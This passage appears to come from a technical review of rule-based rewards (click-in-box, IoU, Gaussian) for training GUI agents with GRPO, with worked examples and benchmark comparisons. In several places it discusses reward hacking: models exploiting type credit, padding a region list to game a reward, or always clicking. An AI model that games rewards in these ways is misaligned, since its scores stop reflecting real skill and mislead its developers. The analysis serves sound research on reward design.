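# Click-accuracy and IoU rewards in reinforcement learning for GUI agents, and their limits for planning and error correction

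## How screen-operating agents are trained with rule-based rewards

A GUI agent is a program that operates a phone or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), as a person does. It reads a screenshot and issues actions such as click, type and scroll. Older automation tools replayed fixed coordinates or looked up elements in a page's code, so a shifted button or renamed field could break them (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*). Today's agents are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. Working from pixels avoids the need for the code behind a screen. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that this code is hard to get on iOS and in desktop programs, and that where it exists, it is long and leaves out layout and icons.

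Since early 2025, many researchers have trained screen-operating agents by reinforcement learning with very simple rule-based rewards, such as whether a click landed inside the right button. These rewards are easy to compute and improve clicking. It is much less clear whether they help agents plan, notice mistakes or finish long tasks. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores show how a given reward affected a small model, but they are weak evidence of how well the best agents use computers in late 2026.

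### One task, six actions

Suppose a phone has an alarm set for 6:30 and its owner writes "move my alarm to 7". In a typical clock app that takes six actions:

1. open the Clock app
2. tap the Alarms tab
3. tap the 6:30 alarm
4. tap 7 on the hour dial
5. tap 00 on the minute dial
6. tap Save

Grounding, one of the two abilities a screen-operating agent needs, means finding the place on the screen that an instruction describes. Given the editing screen and the words "tap Save", the agent has to output a point on the Save button. Cheng and colleagues write this as p(y | s, x), the probability of the location y given the screenshot s and the description x, without including the owner's purpose.

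Navigation means choosing a series of actions across several screens until the task is done. The agent bases each action on the goal, the current screenshot and a history of its actions. It needs the history because a screenshot shows only part of the phone's state. For example, an alarm list shows 6:30 both before the agent has done anything and after it has edited the time without saving.

Researchers similarly divide instructions into low-level ones, which call for one action on the current screen, and high-level ones, which call for a whole sequence. *UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives "Click the menu icon in the top left corner" as an example of a low-level instruction and "Create an event for 2 PM tomorrow" as an example of a high-level one. In the alarm task, "tap Save" would be low-level and "move my alarm to 7" high-level. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats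 grounding as a special case of low-level work, which also includes typing a given text or scrolling. The distinction matters a good deal for interpreting results, because a low-level instruction already contains the plan. An agent told to "tap Save" only has to find the button, not work out that saving comes next.

### Learning from a score

The older way to train these models is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. For a click, the recorded answer is text. Cheng and colleagues trained their model on targets such as "click (0.49, 0.40)", with coordinates as fractions of the screen. Any other point on the same button would work just as well, but the training pushes the model towards one string of digits.

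In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer instead of learning from a provided one. A scoring procedure gives that answer a single number, called the reward, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The reward doesn't explain why an answer scored well or badly. Under the simplest rule, a click that misses the Save button by two pixels and a click in the opposite corner of the screen both receive a reward of 0.

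A "hand-crafted" reward is computed by a rule that a person writes, usually in a few lines of code, rather than by a learned model. The rule compares the agent's action with an annotation, such as a box around the Save button or a recorded action for that screen. The human labour therefore shifts to annotation, and mistakes there directly cause errors in the reward.

The usual alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers but used none for mathematics, code and logic. The stated reason was reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds poor outputs that the reward model scores highly, as tends to happen in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model also takes a lot of computing power. A rule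 based on bounding boxes is much harder to exploit, though it can still be a poor measure of what people wanted.

### Four clicks through GRPO

Most of the agents discussed here learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, the critic, to estimate how good a result to expect. GRPO needs no critic because it samples several answers to the same input and compares them with one another.

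For example, the model is given the editing screen and the instruction "tap Save". It answers four times, with some randomness, each time writing brief reasoning followed by a point. One point lands on Save, and the others land on Cancel, the minute dial and empty space just above Save. The rule gives the point on Save a score of 1 and the others 0.

The mean is 0.25. The hit lies 0.75 above it and each miss lies 0.25 below. The squares of these distances are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which average 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.43. This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four, and it is the form that Hu and colleagues give. Each answer's advantage is then

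advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

| Click lands on | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Cancel | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Minute dial | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Empty space above Save | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages add up to zero. (With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three, they would be +1.5 and −0.5, in the same proportion.)

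The training step uses the advantage as a weight. It raises the probability of every token, or word piece, in the answer that hit and lowers the probability of every token in the three that missed, including the tokens in the reasoning. Because the rule scores only the point, a muddled paragraph about the wrong alarm also gets the +1.73 if the answer hits. To prevent abrupt changes to the model, clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. Some recipes omit the KL penalty.

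When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group were right. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the advantage as √(wrong/right) for a right answer and −√(right/wrong) for a wrong one, where "right" and "wrong" are the number of each in the group. One right answer in four gets √3, the 1.73 above. One in sixteen gets 3.87, while with eight in sixteen each gets only 1, so a rare success affects the training update much more than a common one.

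Giving extra weight to a rare success is useful if the success came from better reasoning. Wang and colleagues object that it could just as well have come from a guess, and that GRPO weights the two alike. They tested this on mathematics and on agents that search for answers to questions, so the size of the effect for GUI agents is unknown. A trained model is much more likely to hit the Save button by luck than a random click would be, because it clicks on things that look like buttons. If it has narrowed the choice to Save and Cancel, a random pick between them is right half the time.

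Now suppose that all four clicks land on Save. The mean is 1, and both the distances from it and the standard deviation are 0. The advantage is therefore 0 divided by 0, which implementations commonly avoid by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, making the advantage 0. Four misses give the same result. In both cases the model learns nothing from the reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a case a "silent group".

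Silent groups, in which the model's answers are all right or all wrong, become more common as training succeeds, because the model gets more inputs right every time. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced the remedy of sampling extra inputs and discarding these groups. In a 32-billion-parameter model, adding this step raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

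In *GUI-R1*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) filtered their data before training. They had a model answer each example ten times and dropped those it got right every time or never. This left 140,000 of roughly 14 million grounding and low-level examples, and 1,500 of about 30,000 high-level ones.

It makes sense to drop the examples that the model never gets right, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce when none of the sampled answers contains the right action. This also limits what the method can teach, since training can make an occasional correct action more consistent but is much less likely to produce one that the model never tries.

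### From mathematics to phones

GRPO dates from 2024, but DeepSeek-R1 made it famous in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a language model by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked solutions. One rule checked the final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. Another checked that the reasoning and the answer were between the right markers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew longer, and the model increasingly reviewed its steps and tried other approaches, although no rule rewarded it for this. An AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might owe something to DeepSeek-R1.

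Training with rule-based rewards interested people who worked on GUI agents because their tasks had a checkable answer, the box around the target, and because they badly wanted models that would reconsider a wrong step. Three systems followed that spring.

UI-R1 came first, in March. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 136 examples, all with low-level instructions. Accuracy on ScreenSpot, a grounding test, rose from 65.0% to 83.3%. Their click examples came from the mobile part of that same test, so the desktop and web scores are the fairer evidence, and these rose too: from 43.2% to 73.3% for icons on web pages, and from 40.0% to 59.3% for icons on the desktop. (The conference version, Lu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *UI-R1*, names other sources for the clicks and reports somewhat different gains, so figures from the two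 versions should not be mixed.)

In April, Luo and colleagues extended the approach to high-level instructions with GUI-R1, an agent that receives the overall goal and its past actions and chooses the next action. They trained it on 3,000 examples from phones, desktops and the web, while OS-Atlas, an earlier agent trained by supervised fine-tuning, used 13 million.

*InfiGUI-R1* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also from April, differs from the others. It began with supervised training on reasoning written by a larger model, then used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, a relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward and does not divide by a standard deviation. In the four-click example above, the hit would get +1 and each miss −0.33. A language model, rather than a hand-crafted rule, sets part of the reward by grading the subgoals it finds in the agent's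 reasoning.

Comparing 3,000 examples with 13 million somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the 3,000 were added to a base model that could already find most ScreenSpot targets. Lu and colleagues report 65.0% accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter base model, while Liu and colleagues list 55.5%, a gap large enough to make a reported gain look much better or worse. Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by holding the base model and the examples fixed. With the 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning reached 80.1% on ScreenSpot, against 63.6% for supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence that training with the reward makes better use of a small dataset, at least for finding things on a screen.

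### Recorded screens and live ones

These methods need little data and no reward model. They also need no working phone, because they train offline on recorded screens. The recordings are often expert trajectories, which are sequences of screens and actions that complete a task. For the alarm, the trajectory would be six screenshots with the right action for each, and training treats them as six separate exercises. In the fourth, the model gets the hour dial and a history of three correct taps, produces a group of answers, and receives a score for each. These answers are never carried out on a phone, so if the model taps Cancel, it scores 0 and is never shown the screen that Cancel would have led to.

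In online training, the agent's actions run in a live or simulated environment, and the next screenshot shows their consequences. If the agent taps Cancel, for example, the editor closes and the agent has to reopen it. Some projects mix online and offline training.

Online training is slower and riskier than offline training, and it requires more infrastructure than the folder of screenshots an offline method needs. Hu and colleagues estimate that a single step in a live interface can take half a second to two seconds, and note that some errors, such as an accidental deletion or purchase, cannot be undone. One of the systems they list trains on 512 environments in parallel.

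The same survey describes UI-R1 and GUI-R1 as rewarding the agent in multi-step tasks only once it reaches the goal. This contradicts the two papers, in which rules score each action separately against a recorded answer. Neither system acted in a live environment during training, so there was no finished attempt to reward.

### What the benchmarks measure

The tests for these agents fall into three groups, which differ in how much of the task they leave to the agent.

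| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as success | In the alarm task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro | One screenshot and one instruction | The point lies in the target's box | Find Save |
| AndroidControl | A recorded screen, the goal and the correct history | The action matches the recorded one | Make the fourth tap after three correct ones |
| AndroidWorld, OSWorld | The goal and a live device | The whole task is complete | Get the alarm to 7:00 |

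Cheng and colleagues introduced the ScreenSpot test along with their agent. It contains 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025). The score is click accuracy, the share of predicted points that fall inside the target's box. UI-R1 and GUI-R1 use the same check as the reward during training.

ScreenSpot-v2 is a corrected version of ScreenSpot of the same size. *OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had found misspelled instructions, instructions for elements not on the screen, and boxes in the wrong place in the original.

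*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is much harder than ScreenSpot. It contains 1,581 instructions from 23 applications, most of them professional programs such as AutoCAD and Photoshop, on full high-resolution screens. The average target fills 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a display of 3840 by 2160 pixels, a square target of that size would be about 76 pixels wide, compared with about 408 for ScreenSpot. If a model predicts a box, its centre counts as the click. The best existing model scored 18.9% when the benchmark appeared.

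AndroidControl consists of recorded phone tasks. In its low-level version, the agent gets the goal and an instruction for the current step, while in the high-level version it gets only the goal. In both, the agent is given the correct history at each step, regardless of what it would have done on the earlier screens. Papers usually report a success rate, labelled "SR", which Luo and colleagues define per step. A step succeeds only if the action type and its details, such as the click point or the text, are both right. The label could be mistaken for the share of whole tasks completed.

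Liu and colleagues present their 71.1% on the high-level version as a result in long-horizon task execution, but they list it beside GUI-R1's per-step figures of 46.6% and 51.7%. If the 71.1% is also a per-step figure, it means that about seven in ten single actions were right, not that the agent finished seven in ten tasks.

AndroidWorld, for phones, and OSWorld, for desktop computers, measure whether the agent completes the task. The agent acts alone on a working system, and each screenshot it receives results from its own earlier actions. If it opens the timer instead of the alarm at step two, it starts step three on the timer screen and has to correct the mistake itself.

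## How a click or a predicted box is turned into a number

In the four-click example, the rule gave 1 to the click on Save and 0 to the other three. Researchers have tried at least six other rules for scoring a location. Under some rules, the highest-scoring answer in a group can be a miss, and GRPO still strengthens that answer most.

Suppose that the Save button runs from (100, 100) at its top-left corner to (200, 140) at its bottom-right, in pixels counted from the top-left of the screen. It is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, with its centre at (150, 120). The model answers with a box, and the click goes to the centre of that box. It gives four answers:

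- Box A, from (125, 110) to (175, 130), has half the button's width and height and sits in its middle. The click hits.
- Box B, from (100, 100) to (320, 140), covers the whole button but runs on much too far to the right. The click, at (210, 120), misses by 10 pixels.
- Box C, from (155, 100) to (255, 140), is the right size but too far to the right. The click, at (205, 120), misses by 5 pixels.
- Box D, from (850, 580) to (950, 620), is also the right size but in another part of the screen.

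### Hits, distances and overlaps

The click reward, or point-in-box rule, depends only on whether the click lands on the button:

reward = 1 if 100 ≤ x ≤ 200 and 100 ≤ y ≤ 140, otherwise 0

Box A gets 1 and the other three get 0. This is close to how a phone works, where a tap anywhere on Save saves the alarm but a tap beside it does not.

A distance threshold replaces the button's outline with a circle around its centre:

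reward = 1 if the click lies within k pixels of the button's centre, otherwise 0

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a radius of 80 pixels, the value that worked best in its experiments. At that setting A, B and C all get 1, since the clicks from B and C are 60 and 55 pixels from the centre. A circle is a poor match for a flat button. A click 70 pixels below the centre lands well outside this button but still scores 1, while a click near the end of a wide search bar hits the bar but scores 0.

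Distance rules are useful when a recording holds only the point someone tapped, with no box around the element. They are also used in testing. *UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) follows OS-ATLAS in counting a click on AndroidControl as correctly placed if it falls within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded point. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels in every direction, which would cover the whole Save button and a good deal around it.

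The IoU reward scores the box instead of the click:

IoU = overlap / (area of predicted box + area of button − overlap)

The button's area is 4,000 square pixels. Box A has an area of 1,000, all of it on the button, so its IoU is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. Box B has an area of 8,800 and contains the whole button, so its IoU is 4,000 / 8,800 = 0.45. The IoU reward therefore ranks B above A, the reverse of the click reward's ranking. If the Cancel button starts just to the right of Save, box B's click lands on Cancel and discards the edit, despite B's higher IoU.

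This reversal has a limit, because a box whose centre misses the button always has an IoU below 0.5. If the centre lies beyond the button's right edge, so does more than half of the box. The denominator of the IoU includes both that outside part and the overlap, so the overlap is less than half of the denominator. The same reasoning applies to the other three edges.

This makes the common thresholded version easy to understand:

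reward = 1 if IoU > 0.5, otherwise 0

Every box that passes this test also has its centre on the target, so the rule is the click reward with some of the hits removed, including box A, whose click is perfect. All four example boxes get 0, so the group provides no training signal.

Liu and colleagues use a softer version with a threshold of 0.7 in InfiGUI-R1, alongside a separate point-in-box reward:

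reward = 1 if IoU ≥ 0.7, otherwise IoU / 0.7

This is more a cap than a threshold, since scores rise steadily up to 0.7 and stay flat after that. The cap is meant to avoid penalising small deviations too heavily. Box A gets 0.36 and box B gets 0.65, so the ranking is still reversed, and a miss can score as much as 0.71.

### Rewards that fall off with distance

Lian and colleagues object that the click reward treats a click on an element's edge and a click at its centre alike. They argue that it teaches a model where an element's boundaries are instead of where its middle is. Their reward peaks at the centre:

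reward = 1 + exp(−4d²) if the click is inside the box, otherwise 0

Here d is the horizontal distance from the centre divided by half the button's width, or the vertical distance divided by half its height, whichever is larger. It is 0 at the centre and 1 anywhere on the outline, so points with equal scores form rectangles with the same proportions as the button. A click at the centre of Save gets 2. At (195, 120), close to the right edge, d is 0.9 and the reward is 1.04. A click outside the button gets 0, even if it is close to the edge.

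Because the reward peaks at the target's centre, GRPO can still learn when all the answers hit, whereas the plain click reward scores them all the same and gives no learning signal. Tapping the exact middle of a Save button has no practical benefit on a phone, but centred clicks help UI-AGILE at test time. It can split a large screenshot into four parts, propose a click in each, and crop a small image around each click for another model to judge, and the crop is better when the click is centred.

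Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G2*, extend the slope beyond the button. Their model predicts a box, and they treat both that box and the target as two-dimensional bell curves, or Gaussians. Each curve's standard deviation is half the box's width horizontally and half its height vertically, so for Save it is 50 and 20 pixels. One part of the reward, the Gaussian point reward, depends on how far the predicted centre is from the true one:

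point reward = exp(−½ [(dx / 50)² + (dy / 20)²])

For box B, dx is 60 and dy is 0, which gives exp(−0.72) = 0.49. Box C is slightly closer and gets 0.55.

The other part, the coverage reward, measures how far the two bell curves overlap, using a standard quantity called the Bhattacharyya coefficient. Write Σp and Σt for the covariance matrices of the predicted and true boxes (here, just their squared standard deviations on the diagonal), Σ for the average of the two, and Δ for the vector between the centres. Then

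coverage = exp(−⅛ ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ − ½ ln[det Σ / √(det Σp × det Σt)])

The first term in the exponent lowers the score for a misplaced centre, and the second lowers it for the wrong size or shape. Box A has the right centre but half the width and height, so only the second term applies. The averaged variances are 1,562.5 and 250, and their product is 390,625. Dividing that by √(62,500 × 1,000,000) = 250,000 gives 1.5625, so the coverage reward is 1 / √1.5625 = 0.80. Tang and colleagues add the point and coverage rewards with equal weight, for a maximum of 2.

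| Rule | A: small, centred | B: too wide, misses | C: near miss | D: far miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-box | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 80 pixels of centre | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0 |
| IoU above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU / 0.7, capped at 1 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Centre-peaked (UI-AGILE) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian point | 1 | 0.49 | 0.55 | ≈ 0 |
| Gaussian coverage | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.86 | ≈ 0 |
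| Gaussian total (GUI-G2) | 1.80 | 1.30 | 1.41 | ≈ 0 |

The Gaussian total ranks the hit first, the near miss C second and the far miss last, which is roughly the order a person would choose. The coverage reward alone would not produce this order, because it scores the only hit lowest of the three boxes near the button.

If the four boxes form one GRPO group, the advantages are as follows.

| Rule | A: small, centred | B: too wide, misses | C: near miss | D: far miss |
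|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-box | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| IoU | +0.01 | +1.26 | +0.26 | −1.53 |
| Gaussian total | +0.99 | +0.26 | +0.41 | −1.67 |

With plain IoU, training makes box B, a miss, more likely and barely changes the probability of the only hit. With the Gaussian total, training raises the probability of the hit most, but it also makes both nearby misses more likely, because the far miss lowers the average reward.

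Tang and colleagues' reward gives little guidance when a prediction is far from the button, so their claim that it gives useful guidance from any starting position is only partly true. If a box of the right size is centred 200 pixels to the side of the button's centre, the point reward is 0.0003. The coverage reward fades more slowly and is still 0.14. At box D, both are practically zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify tiny differences when the whole group is far off, but once one answer lands near the button, the far misses all get almost the same score.

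A more basic worry is that distance on a screen is a poor measure of how wrong a click is. A click at (198, 138), just inside the corner of Save, gets a Gaussian point reward of 0.42, less than the 0.49 for box B, whose click might land on Cancel. Tang and colleagues justify the Gaussian shape with recorded human clicks, which cluster around the centres of elements. That clustering reflects where people aim and how imprecise their hands are, so it isn't evidence that a click on the neighbouring button is nearly right. The Gaussian reward is justified only if it trains a better model.

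### Comparing the rules in training

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the same data for 500 steps with four different rewards, then measured click accuracy on ScreenSpot.

| The model outputs | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A box | IoU above 0.5 | 79.9% |
| A box | IoU | 81.6% |
| A point | Within 80 pixels of centre | 82.7% |
| A point | Point-in-box | 83.4% |

The untrained model scored 72.6%, and supervised fine-tuning with the same number of steps reached 82.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore did better or worse than supervised fine-tuning depending on the reward. Kang and colleagues conclude that the best reward is the one that matches the model's task, which is to put a point on an element.

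This is sensible, but the experiment can't quite establish it, because the output format changes along with the reward. The two IoU runs produce boxes and the other two produce points, and part of the gap may come from points being easier to produce. Comparisons within each format are cleaner. Replacing the IoU threshold with plain IoU gained 1.7 percentage points, even though plain IoU can reward a miss, perhaps because it leaves fewer groups without a training signal. The distance threshold and point-in-box rewards differ by 0.7 percentage points, or about nine of ScreenSpot's 1,272 instructions.

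Other settings mattered at least as much. Kang and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.4% to 85.6% by weakening the KL penalty, and to 87.4% by also making the penalty grow with the reward. Sampling eight answers per group instead of six then lowered it to 83.9%. That 3.5-point drop is as large as the gap between the best and worst location rewards. It has no obvious explanation, since a larger group should give a better estimate of the average. A difference of a point or two between rewards could easily disappear or reverse in another setup.

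Tang and colleagues kept the output format fixed. Their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, always predicts a box, and they trained on about 100,000 examples. These are the results on ScreenSpot-v2:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| IoU above 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Point-in-box plus IoU above 0.5 | 86.5% |
| Point-in-box | 87.4% |
| Gaussian, same width for every element | 87.8% |
| Gaussian, but 0 outside the element | 88.4% |
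| Gaussian coverage only | 90.2% |
| Gaussian point only | 92.1% |
| Gaussian point plus coverage | 93.3% |

As Kang and colleagues also found, the IoU threshold does worse than point-in-box. Adding the threshold to the click reward doesn't help either. The Gaussian reward loses most of its advantage if it stops at the element's edge or if its width doesn't adapt to the element's size, so smoothness alone explains little of that advantage.

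The size of the advantage is harder to believe. In their main results, Tang and colleagues list the untrained base model at 88.8% on the same test. By that figure, training on 100,000 examples with the click reward made the model slightly worse. Kang and colleagues, starting from a lower score, gained more than ten points with the same kind of reward. The runs with sparse rewards may simply have gone badly.

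Tang and colleagues also trained the model with random rewards, to check that it was not improving merely because it was training on something. Random rewards had improved some language models in other domains. In this test, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.9% over 3,000 steps with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and from 88.6% to 84.5% when a coin toss set each reward to 0 or 1. This is good evidence that the location information in the reward matters. But the 87.9% from random rewards is still higher than the 87.4% from the click reward, which is hard to explain if the click-reward run worked as it should.

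In the tests of the bell curve's width, the final model uses a standard deviation of half the element's width and height and scores 93.3%, but a variant described as having the same setting scores 91.4%. Either one description is wrong or the same setting can produce scores almost two points apart.

UI-AGILE's reward is 0 everywhere outside the element, as in the Gaussian variant that scored 88.4%, but its 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 with only 9,000 training examples. So a reward that extends past the element's edge is evidently not necessary for a score above 90%. The comparison is imperfect because UI-AGILE differs from GUI-G2 in other ways, including a method for rescuing silent groups. Together, these results suggest that rewards tied to the click beat thresholded overlap, and that credit for near misses probably helps, but by much less than the 5.9 points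 in the table.

### Scoring a click and a box together

Some designs from 2026 ask the model for a click and a box as separate outputs, and score both. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-C2*, use

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.6 × click + 0.3 × IoU

The format term is 1 if the answer contains both a point and a box. The click term is itself a mixture, with 0.6 for a hit plus up to 0.4 that decays with distance from the target:

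click = 0.6 × hit + 0.4 × exp(−2 (distance / scale)²)

The distance is 0 anywhere inside the target, so every hit gets the full distance score of 1. If the model outputs box A and clicks its centre, it gets 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.775. If it outputs box B and clicks that box's centre, it gets 0.236 plus at most 0.24 for clicking close to the target. With these weights, the IoU term can no longer rank a miss above a hit, because a hit gets at least 0.7 even with a box whose IoU is 0, while a miss with a perfect box gets less than 0.64.

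This system also uses the predicted box to decide whether to zoom in. If the box covers less than 3% of the screenshot, the system crops the image around the click and predicts again, and it may repeat this once on the cropped view. A box that is too large for a tiny icon can therefore cause a missed click, because the system doesn't zoom in. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has tiny targets, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 37.0% with no crops, 41.4% with one, and 46.4% with up to two.

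After each crop, the model gets a further reward based on how the new click compares with the best earlier one. The reward is the new click's score plus 0.5 times any improvement, or minus 0.8 times any decline. If the score rises from 0.3 to 1 after zooming in, the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35. If it falls from 1 to 0.3, the reward is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.7 = −0.26. This discourages the model from abandoning a correct click, but only within the search for one element on one screen.

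Li and colleagues never set the IoU weight to zero, so how much the IoU term contributes is unknown. They tried click and IoU weights of 0.5 and 0.4, which gave 45.7% accuracy, and of 0.7 and 0.2, which gave 46.1%. All three results are within about eleven of the benchmark's 1,581 instructions of each other, so the exact weights hardly seem to matter. Giving harder examples more weight in training had a larger effect, as accuracy fell to 43.7% without it.

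Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same arrangement in *AdaZoom-GUI*, with a newer base model, Qwen3-VL-4B. Their reward is a weighted average of a point-in-box term and an IoU term, each with its own format check, and the predicted box again decides whether to zoom. They give no value for the weight and test no alternatives. On ScreenSpot-Pro, training raised accuracy from 59.5% to 61.6%, and zooming in on small targets raised it to 70.6%. Accuracy reached 76.8% when a model with 397 billion parameters first rewrote the instruction as a detailed description of the target. Training with the location reward therefore accounts for about 2 of the 17 points gained.

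On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, zooming in every time lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 91.6%, while zooming only when the predicted box was small gave 94.5%. A usable estimate of the element's size is therefore useful, but the click reward does not directly train the model to produce one.

### From a location to a whole step

A navigation task also involves typing, scrolling and going back, so the reward has to cover more than locations. The usual step reward adds a score for following the required format, a score for matching the recorded action's type, and a score for matching its arguments, such as the click point or the text to type.

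Liu and colleagues give the weights for InfiGUI-R1:

total = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × accuracy

accuracy = 0.2 × type + 0.8 × arguments

The arguments count only if the action type is right, and accuracy counts only if the format is right. If the recorded action is a tap on Save, a well-formed tap on Save gets 1. A well-formed tap in the wrong place gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, before any credit for subgoals. A well-formed scroll gets 0.1, and a tap on Save in the wrong format gets 0.

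The reward includes a format term because a program has to extract the action from the model's text, but this term can be needlessly strict. Kang and colleagues began with an all-or-nothing check, so the model could lose its reward for omitting a closing tag or putting coordinates in round brackets instead of square ones. They replaced this with partial credit for each tag and for the right number of coordinates, and read the numbers from the answer however they were formatted. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 79.9%, which is too little to mean much. Tang and colleagues' model outputs only four numbers, and adding a format reward changed its accuracy from 93.3% to 93.2%.

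Papers disagree more about whether to give separate credit for the action type. *BTL-UI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rejects it, arguing that scoring type and arguments separately breaks one action into two unrelated parts, leads to reward hacking and keeps the agent from understanding what its actions are for. Its action term is 1 if the type and all the arguments are right and 0 otherwise, so a click in the wrong place scores 0 on this term.

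If most recorded actions are clicks, a model could hack the reward by always clicking somewhere, which would earn the type credit on most steps even if it couldn't tell which action was right. With InfiGUI-R1's weights, the reward on each of those steps would be 0.28 instead of 0.1. The model would learn how common clicks are in the data but not when to use them.

The argument for type credit is that it can provide a training signal when every answer in a group would otherwise get the same score. Suppose the model gives four well-formed answers, two clicks in the wrong place and two scrolls. An all-or-nothing action term gives all four 0. With type credit, the scores are 0.28, 0.28, 0.1 and 0.1, so training shifts the model from scrolling towards clicking. If the right action is a click, this helps because later attempts then have a chance of landing on Save.

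How strongly training favors one answer over another depends on the algorithm as well as the reward weights. Under InfiGUI-R1's method, the clicks get advantages of +0.12 and the scrolls −0.12. Under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, they would get +1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been fully right and two completely wrong. When a group has no right answer, GRPO therefore reinforces a partly correct answer as strongly as a fully correct one, which makes reward hacking a more serious concern than under InfiGUI-R1's method.

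BTL-UI uses GRPO, and its total reward is less strict than its action term. Before reasoning, the model lists up to five screen regions that seem relevant, which Zhang and colleagues call the "blink" phase. A separate reward compares these regions with annotated ones by IoU and gives credit according to the most important region the model found. Correct formatting earns another 1. A response that clicks in the wrong place can therefore still earn the format and blink rewards. The model can also game the blink reward by listing extra regions, since only the best match counts and irrelevant regions carry no penalty.

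Zhang and colleagues offer no direct evidence that type credit causes hacking. On the high-level version of AndroidControl, reinforcement learning without their additions reached a step accuracy of 65.4%, and the full system reached 69.2%. But the full system adds both the annotated regions and the new reward, so the gain could come from either. The annotations alone raised the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning from 60.6% to 65.6%. A proper test would change only the credit for action type and keep the data and the rest of the reward fixed, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report one.

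Silent groups, in which none of the model's answers to an example scores, were common in UI-AGILE's training. Lian and colleagues used two examples per training step, and the model answered each one eight times. In the first pass through the data, both examples had at least one scoring answer in only 61.8% of steps. In the other 38.2%, one or both had none, so somewhere between 19.1% and 38.2% of the examples would have taught the model nothing.

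Lian and colleagues make the task easier instead of making the reward more generous. When all eight answers to an example score 0, they crop the screenshot to 60% of its width and height and let the model try again, up to four attempts in total. They choose the crop at random from several that contain the whole target, because a target that was always in the middle would teach the model to click the middle. They credit this method with a 12.4% improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro for their 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 10% for the centre-peaked reward. The method avoids the hacking problem because it never rewards a wrong click. However, it helps only when the model has trouble finding something on the screen, and not when it scrolls instead of clicking.

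## What location rewards do to box size, answer length and reasoning

Because GRPO reinforces whole answers, a location reward can also change things it doesn't score, such as the length of the reasoning before a click. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for such side effects in grounding. For their analysis, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 900 examples, 300 each from phones, the web and desktop programs, with eight answers per example and no KL penalty.

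### Smaller boxes for hits, larger boxes for overlap

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model outputs a box and the click goes to its centre. When they rewarded only clicks that landed inside the target, click accuracy on ScreenSpot rose, the boxes shrank, and IoU fell late in training. Rewarding only IoU raised IoU, but the boxes grew and accuracy fell.

The boxes shrink even though the hit rule ignores their size. Zhou and colleagues attribute both trends to the way GRPO selects among samples. It reinforces the whole of a high-scoring answer, so if the boxes that hit tend to be smaller than the boxes that miss, the model learns to draw smaller boxes.

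For example, suppose the model draws a box for the Save button from the earlier examples, which runs from (100, 100) to (200, 140), and gets only the right-hand edge wrong. If the box is too narrow, its centre is still on the button, but if it extends past x = 300, its centre is off the button. Every miss therefore comes from a box that is too wide, so training on hits moves the edge inwards.

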